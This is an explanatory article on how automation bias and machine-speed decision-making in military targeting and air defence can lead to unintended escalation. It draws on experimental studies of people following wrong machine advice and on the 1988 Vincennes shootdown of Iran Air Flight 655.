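# Automation bias and machine-speed warfare as causes of unintended escalation

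## What are automation bias, machine speed and unintended escalation?

Armed forces increasingly use software to identify threats, rank targets and recommend responses. In most cases a person must still approve the result or can stop it. But people tend to rely on automated systems more than their reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Fighting can also reach machine speed, where sensing, deciding and acting happen too fast for people to check or intervene. Either can let a software error lead to an attack, and the attack can cause unintended escalation, in which a conflict intensifies or widens even though no side's leaders chose that.

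An invented case shows how automation bias and machine speed can lead to unintended escalation. A frigate patrols a strait in the fifth week of a war between two coastal states. Its combat software combines radar tracks, radio emissions and flight paths, and labels an approaching aircraft hostile. The aircraft is actually a patrol plane from a neutral neighbour, and its transponder has failed. If it were an attacker, it would be close enough to fire in 40 seconds. A sailor at another console says the aircraft's radar looks like the type the neighbour flies. The officer on watch sees a red symbol and a recommendation to engage, and fires, killing eleven people. The neighbour's government concludes that the frigate's side has attacked it. The next morning, its navy enters the war by sinking one of that side's supply ships.

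### Relying on the machine

The officer made a commission error, which means she acted on a machine's wrong advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes this from an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The crew would have made an omission error if a real missile had come in while the screen stayed blank and they had ignored a lookout's shout because no alarm had sounded.

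Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the machine's record justifies, so following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always automation bias. If the frigate's software had been right 999 times in 1,000 in waters like these, and the sailor's guesses were poor, firing might have been a reasonable judgment with a terrible result. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the task at hand justifies. Software that performed well over open ocean may do much worse in a strait full of airliners and neutral patrols, and an officer who trusts it equally in both places has miscalibrated her trust.

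Calibrated trust sometimes means leaving the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from US aircraft carriers. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the climb angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who grabbed the stick would be showing algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when it should be followed. The frigate's crew could make the same error. Shaken by the deaths, they might dismiss the next hostile label, and if that aircraft really was an attacker, they could lose the ship.

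### Who decides, and on what

The frigate's software worked as a decision-support system, which sorts information and recommends targets, threats or actions to a person who decides. It was also connected to the ship's weapons, but many decision-support systems have no such connection. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe one in use at a headquarters in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the software recommends a weapon already in the area, with a note that its blast is larger. The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds.

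Military writers describe a person's place in such arrangements as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can stop the system, which otherwise acts on its own. When people are out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene. The same ship can switch between these arrangements. According to Kahn and colleagues, one setting on the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system identifies threatening targets and leaves the crew to engage them by hand, while another fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone halts it.

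The officer on the frigate was in the loop, but their involvement did not change the outcome. A person who approves whatever the screen shows adds little more than a few seconds' delay, which is why Kahn argues that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" gives a false sense of security.

Official definitions still depend heavily on the human role. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's categories, in Directive 3000.09, are based mainly on what the operator does in selecting targets. Users routinely conflate these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to a larger gap in the directive as it stood when they wrote, which left out decision-support systems altogether on the presumption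 that software which only recommends leaves human judgment intact. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### The decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. On the frigate, the radar observed the aircraft. Orientation means working out what the observations mean, and here the software did most of this by labelling the track "hostile". The officer decided, and the missile launch was the act. The aircraft's destruction changed the situation, and the cycle began again for both the frigate and the neighbour.

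Boyd's idea appeals to soldiers because a side that completes the cycle faster can act before its enemy understands what is going on. Software speeds up observing and orienting the most, so the human decision becomes the slow step and commanders come under pressure to shorten it. The drawback is in the second step, orienting. The software had classified the aircraft as hostile before the officer looked at it, so she never judged its identity herself. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, doubts that AI can reliably help people understand a situation, let alone replace them in that work.

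Whether a decision happens at machine speed depends on how long the necessary check takes, not on a fixed number of seconds. Suppose a call to the aircraft on the emergency radio channel takes 25 seconds, including time for a reply, and a request to fleet headquarters for the neighbour's patrol schedule takes two minutes. In 40 seconds the officer can make the call but cannot get the schedule. If only the schedule would have exposed the mistake, she is fighting at machine speed even if she feels calm.

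Time pressure can also come from an analyst's own side, through the volume of work it expects. An analyst ashore who must clear 960 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift has 30 seconds for each, even with no enemy aircraft in sight.

Speed probably strengthens automation bias as well. The machine's answer appears at once, while contrary evidence takes time to find and weigh, so a person in a hurry sees mostly what supports the machine's answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways hold that operators verify less in fast-moving operations, particularly when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, but they offer no test results for this. Kahn and colleagues say, more cautiously, that time pressure, workload and stress can worsen the bias or reduce it. The experiments on how often people follow wrong advice are a better guide than either statement.

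Giving people more time to decide does not by itself prevent automation bias. Britain's Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Kahn and colleagues count this as a notable case of automation bias because those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence of the fault. They had time to check. Extra time can prevent such mistakes only if people use it to question what the system tells them.

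### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, sets out the standard definitions. It defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is vertical when a side uses heavier weapons and horizontal when it draws in new territory or countries, as the frigate did. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides may not share them. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles to attack an air-defence site because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

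That was inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line that matters to the opponent, though the actor did not expect it to. Morgan and colleagues give a far more serious example from Korea in 1950, when United Nations forces advanced north after repelling the North Korean invasion. Officials raised the possibility that China would intervene but dismissed it. China did intervene, and the war went on for two more years.

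In deliberate escalation, the actor knowingly crosses the line for some advantage, as Germany did in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy. In accidental escalation, an error, malfunction or unauthorised act raises the level of conflict. On 24 August 1940, for example, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

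The political scientist Barry Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, uses a broader idea of inadvertent escalation. He examines how ordinary land, sea and air operations can create pressure for nuclear escalation without a mindless accident or a preference for nuclear war, for instance when conventional attacks begin to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, lists the three causes Posen identifies: the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself look threatening to its rival; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favour the offensive. None of these requires a machine to malfunction. Software that works as designed can recommend a militarily sensible strike when nobody has considered how the other side would interpret it.

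The frigate's mistake counts as accidental because Morgan and colleagues include attacks on misidentified targets in that category. A small change makes the case much harder to classify. Suppose intelligence software ashore wrongly reports that the neighbour's air force has attacked the frigate. An admiral believes the report and orders a strike on the neighbour's airfield, knowing that this will widen the war. The order is deliberate, the weapons work and everyone obeys, but the admiral is responding to an attack that never happened.

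Writers disagree about what to call deliberate escalation based on a false report. Morgan and colleagues say only that it "resembles accidental escalation in some ways", yet a footnote in the same study includes the Gulf of Tonkin incident among accidental cases. In August 1964 two American destroyers defended themselves for hours against North Vietnamese attacks that historians now accept never happened. The United States responded with air strikes, and Congress authorised the president to use force. HCSS's *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), a Dutch study of war between Russia and the West, classes a Russian attack based on erroneous intelligence as unintentional escalation. Johnson, writing about nuclear use, thinks a false assessment blurs the line between intended and unintended. The Dutch usage fits the admiral's case best, because no leader on either side chose the resulting war with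 an accurate view of the facts.

Each type of escalation calls for a different remedy. Morgan and colleagues recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and sound rules of engagement against accidental escalation. None of these addresses the admiral's case. He knows where the threshold is, and his forces are under control. A threat of retaliation is less likely to deter him because he believes the other side has already struck. Someone has to find the false report before he acts on it, and automation bias and haste both make that harder.

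### From a wrong label to a wider war

A machine error has to pass through four more links before it becomes escalation.

| Link | On the frigate | Where automation bias acts | Where speed acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error | Software labels a neutral aircraft hostile | No direct effect | Less sensor data before the label appears |
| Human acceptance | The officer believes the label over the sailor | Its main effect | Fewer checks, and probably stronger bias |
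| Military action | The missile launches | No direct effect | Little chance to call the attack off |
| The opponent's reading | The neighbour sees a deliberate attack | Returns if the neighbour's analysts over-trust their own software | Less time to investigate |
| The opponent's response | Its navy sinks a supply ship | Returns if software recommends the reply | The reply may come before an explanation does |

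The chain can break at any link. The sailor might have persuaded the officer, or the neighbour might have accepted an apology. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that tension makes an apology less likely to be accepted, because people under threat more readily mistake an error for an intentional act. It also argues that the danger should be measured by the number and severity of the errors a system's supervisors miss, rather than by its overall error rate. For the last link, the think tank CNAS (2022) wants officers to assess escalation risk separately in their planning, considering how likely the enemy is to respond with heavier force or a wider fight and how bad that would be. If automated systems on both sides respond to one another, the whole chain could repeat before anyone steps in, a hypothetical that writers call a flash war.

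A hypothetical example shows how the risk of escalation grows with the number of recommendations. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong, people accept half of the wrong ones, and nine in ten of those lead to an attack. Suppose also that the opponent reads a quarter of these attacks as deliberate and escalates in response to a fifth of those. The result is about one escalation for every 4,400 recommendations. At ten recommendations a day, that is one escalation roughly every 15 months. At 1,000 a day, it is one every four or five days, even if the software and staff are no worse than before. This calculation understates the risk because it treats each error as separate. One corrupted data feed can mislabel a dozen aircraft in an afternoon, and a neighbouring state that forgave the first shootdown is unlikely to forgive a third.

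## How often do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

In the main experiments, people followed a machine's wrong advice in about 8% to 75% of cases. An average of these figures would mean little, because the participants, tasks and ways of counting errors differed. The highest rates come from tasks in which people were busy or had no good way to check the advice, and both conditions are common in military work.

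### Early experiments with flight tasks and missiles

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 1992 study in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75% of the pilots complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even without the automated checklist.

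In the best-known experiment, published seven years later as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended responses. The people without the computer did better. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment and gives more details, which complicate that result.

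Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

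The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Six other times, the aid recommended a response that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six recommendations, or about 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

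On average, the students guessed that the aid's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, so warning users that a system makes mistakes may do little to protect them.

Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. If this is the experiment published in 1999, the unaided students did better only where the aid failed. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how much harm its failures do. Five more correct responses may justify the aid in a routine task, but not if each of the four wrong responses launches a missile.

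Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, examined this question in a weapons task. For *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, she and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to redirect a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight to a newly discovered target. A printed table showed them which missiles could reach which targets and how much time remained to decide. In one of two trials, the table also ranked three candidate missiles. For half the students the ranking was wrong, because they had a piece of intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account.

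Students decided faster with the ranking, whether or not it was correct. Their overall accuracy with and without it did not differ significantly. But they chose the wrong missile more often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 40 tries). The students with a wrong ranking also had an extra fact to work into their decision, which weakens this evidence. Cummings and Guerlain say that the result does not establish cause and effect, but they thought the risk serious enough to leave the recommendations out of their next prototype.

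The missile experiment does capture a kind of error that is likely in war, in which the algorithm calculates correctly from its data but the person has relevant information that the data lacks. The frigate in the strait was a similar case, because a sailor recognised the neighbour's radar when the software did not.

### Why people stop checking

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The frigate's officer showed the strong form, because she had heard the sailor's doubts.

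Skitka tested for the strong form by making the contrary evidence impossible to miss. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down engine one, while the gauges indicated engine two. Each student made 18 choices, and was told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1, so someone with no preference would average zero. The average was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students did much the same in a scenario about a car, averaging −0.01.

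Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they act before they check, which is the weak form. This is encouraging because it suggests that people weigh contrary evidence sensibly once they see it. But the students had plenty of time and exact percentages for both sources. A crew in combat seldom knows how reliable its software is in the waters where it is operating, let alone how reliable a colleague's hunch is.

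High past reliability is probably the most awkward of the conditions that discourage people from checking a machine's advice, because it is also what buyers want. A person who has checked several hundred correct labels has learned that checking is usually a waste of effort. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs and what affects it, and later experimenters used its definition of the bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

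*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper on medical software, says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A watch officer at four in the morning could easily face all three conditions. Lighter workloads would not eliminate automation bias, though. Jovchevski and colleagues point to evidence that doctors show it even when they have only one task, such as reading a heart trace.

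Research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues suggests that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of just helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. A display that reads "engage" is riskier in this respect than one that shows the aircraft's speed, height and radio emissions and leaves the conclusion to the officer.

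Jovchevski and colleagues also list time pressure as a cause, but they would not blame automation bias for an error if operators had no reasonable chance to verify the output. They would call it wrongful use of the system by whoever set up the work that way. This is a fair distinction, and it stops commanders from blaming a junior officer's psychology for errors that their own schedule made unavoidable. But because the missile hits the same aircraft either way, the distinction doesn't change how the other side reacts.

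People can also feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine. In the flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations don't establish whether the feeling came before the errors, and students who had relied on the aid may have said only afterwards that it had taken over responsibility.

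Adding a second person as a safeguard made no difference to the number of errors in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone while the others worked in pairs. Across the experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong recommendations. The second student in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so an undistracted checker might still help, but military staff who check other people's work are usually distracted too.

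In that experiment, neither telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. Clearer responsibility may also help. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) cites flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

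### Does expertise protect people?

Professionals might follow wrong advice less often than students do. The clearest test comes from medicine, where Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms. The share read correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because an AI product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long.

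The figures from real clinical work are lower. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and one in ten cases led to unnecessary treatment.

Wrong advice from language models may be more persuasive because it is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model still showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

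Radiologists do a different job from military officers and can usually take more time over a decision, but they spend years learning to read images, which is close to what an imagery analyst does. If they are still this likely to follow a machine's wrong advice, military training probably does not remove the problem either.

### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment on a military task used ordinary citizens. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

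Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They learned the identifying features and did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. After each answer, the participant received a recommendation from a team member and could change the answer.

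The researchers varied three things about the recommendation: whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong, which was decided at random. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers 23% of the time on average. Horowitz and Kahn then compared how often people switched after advice from the AI with their background in AI, measured by an index of factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People at the bottom of the index switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those at the top 16%. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%.

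Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it. Those who know a little rely on it most, because they have heard what it can do but not how it fails. Experts know both. Armed forces rushing to familiarise their staff with AI should check whether this explanation is right, because if it is, a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to follow bad advice.

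The evidence for this curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Switching is not the same as automation bias, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the top of the curve has little data. The gap between the middle and the bottom of the index is also just five percentage points. Another result does suggest that real knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at telling when to switch, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

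Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI had a less predictable effect. People switched more for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. The public seems to expect better advice from an AI that is still in testing than from a human analyst at the same stage.

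### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
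| Changed answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias, share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues give two sets of switching rates without explaining the difference, but in both, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians. The last three rows cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in the harder rounds could not always see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer. Kahn and colleagues counted a switch to a wrong answer as automation bias if the AI had recommended that answer. The rates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that adjusts for age,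 sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians and have better calibrated trust. They suggest military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. They base their conclusion partly on the finding that cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while civilians hardly did. Cadets were also less inclined than civilians to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

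The civilians could barely do the task. They scored 52% in practice, when guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively, so some of what the experiment counts as automation bias among civilians may be sensible behaviour. The cadets could identify the aircraft themselves and had less reason to take advice. The gap between the two groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

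Only participants who started with the right answer could switch to a wrong one, so the cadets, who were better at recognising aircraft, had more chances to make this error. If practice scores carried over to the easier rounds, the cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about one time in three. Adjusting for this makes the difference between the groups larger, but it does not show whether training in AI or skill at recognising aircraft caused it.

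The preference for well-tested advisers is also hard to interpret. In this experiment, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the label. In service, a well-tested system should be right more often, so the cadets' habit is probably a healthy one. It would lead them to follow wrong advice when a well-tested system met conditions its testers had not anticipated, such as a neutral patrol plane with a broken transponder.

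The figures for algorithm aversion, which seem to show that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, are probably inflated. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, nearly all of them, so their total must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If such rounds were not counted as rejections, the published figure would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations, since the AI was right about half the time.

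Algorithm aversion is still a danger. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct information from its combat system when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Their experiment does not show how common such rejection is.

Other differences between the groups make it harder to attribute the gap to West Point's teaching. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used AI chatbots between those dates. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. They accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the later date. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one institution. In the model, AI background had no significant effect within these two groups, so the results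 don't support the idea that knowledge of AI explains the gap.

No lives were at stake in the experiment either. The cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks for a survey that took about 12 minutes. They faced no enemy, no superior was waiting for an answer, and their attention had not been dulled by a long run of correct labels. The experiment also could not measure omission errors. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want similar tests with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. Until someone runs those tests, the 8% figure is best read as what alert young people can achieve on a task they understand.

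### Advice about killing

People did far worse in an experiment that made the stakes more vivid. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants play the operator of an armed drone and reminded them that a mistake could kill children. Participants saw eight images in a row for 0.65 seconds apiece, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

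The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed with participants at random half the time, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed their answer in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Decisions about whether to fire followed the same pattern.

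Human likeness made little difference. Participants reversed their answers 68% of the time for a talking humanoid robot and 65% of the time for a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. Their opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, although nobody had shown them evidence that it was good at the task.

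The results probably differ from West Point's largely because the cadets had a way to check the advice. In the easier rounds, they could compare the aircraft with a guide to its features. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image shown for less than a second, and their confidence averaged about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed it. An analyst who receives a finished target recommendation, without the intercepts and images behind it, may be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

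Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. The experiments show how easily uncertain people give way, but they included no human adviser for comparison. Uncertain people often defer to other people too, so the results don't show whether they defer more readily to a machine.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets each worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a realistic command exercise. They then chose, on a five-step scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended the choice that would minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians.

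Nearly half the cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. This was not a test of automation bias, because a moral dilemma has no correct answer to show who relied too much on advice. All the cadets received advice, so some might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. But the results suggest that after months of working together, a robot can sway future officers on matters of life and death about as much as a person can.

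### When most alarms are false

Laboratory rates do not translate directly into mistaken attacks, because the number of attacks also depends on how often the machine gives wrong advice. That in turn depends on how rare real threats are. Suppose software classifies 10,000 radar tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 99% of hostile tracks (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity).

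If 10 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, a system that flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones will raise, on average, 9.9 correct alarms and 99.9 false ones. About 91% of its alarms will be false, and an operator who accepts them all will attack about 100 harmless aircraft to hit about 10 hostile ones.

The same software labels 9,900 of the 10,000 tracks correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. An operator who remembers that figure may expect alarms to be right 99 times in 100, but they are right only about 9 times in 100. This is an error of arithmetic as much as of trust, and a machine's good overall record makes it easier to make.

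The right amount of trust in the same software changes with the situation. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, as they might be during a large raid, the software would raise 990 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms would be false. The most dangerous period may be a crisis just before any fighting. Hostile aircraft are still rare then, so most alarms are false, but crews expect an attack and are ready to believe the alarms.

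The experiments give a rough idea of how much a human check could help in the first case. If operators accepted false alarms as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, about 8% of the time, they would still attack eight harmless aircraft. At the flight-task students' rate of 65%, they would attack 65. Real operators would also notice that most alarms were false and might begin to dismiss them all. They would then spare the harmless aircraft but also ignore the ten real attackers.

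To avoid both errors, an operator needs strong evidence that separates real alarms from false ones. An alarm on its own has a 9% chance of being real. To raise that to 90%, a second piece of evidence must be about 90 times more likely to appear when the aircraft is hostile than when it is harmless. It must also be independent of the software. A second screen that uses the same radar data will tend to repeat the same mistake, and an operator who sees the two agree will only become more confident in the wrong answer.

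## What went wrong in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns?

American crews operating highly automated air defences shot down three aircraft that posed no threat to them. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three crew members aboard the two jets. The Vincennes crew passed on reports that contradicted accurate data on their own screens, while the Patriot crews acted on false data.

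### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, was helping to protect shipping in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark, and commanders had since reminded captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. At 10:13 a.m. Iranian time, the Vincennes entered combat for the first time when it opened fire on Iranian gunboats.

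Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Much depended on the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a code in reply. Mode II codes come from military aircraft, while Mode III codes can come from any aircraft.

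| Time | What Aegis recorded (distances in nautical miles) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New aircraft 47 miles away, Mode III code 6760 | An operator entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet and climbing, 34 miles away, same code | A supervisor saw a Mode II code and reported a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The air-warfare officer told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching |
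| 10:22 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles | The captain held his fire |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Soon afterwards, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles | The captain turned the firing key and two missiles launched |

The Mode II code was probably real but came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF device did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept querying the area around the airfield, and atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried back a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator queried Flight 655 again and got only a Mode III code. By then, several people had heard "F-14", and someone soon attached that label to the track on the large screen the captain used.

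The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts thought stress had led him to fit what he saw to his belief that a fighter was attacking, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and that listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude. Another crew member later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes showed the aircraft at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

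The air-warfare officer passed the descent report to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking the console in front of him. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

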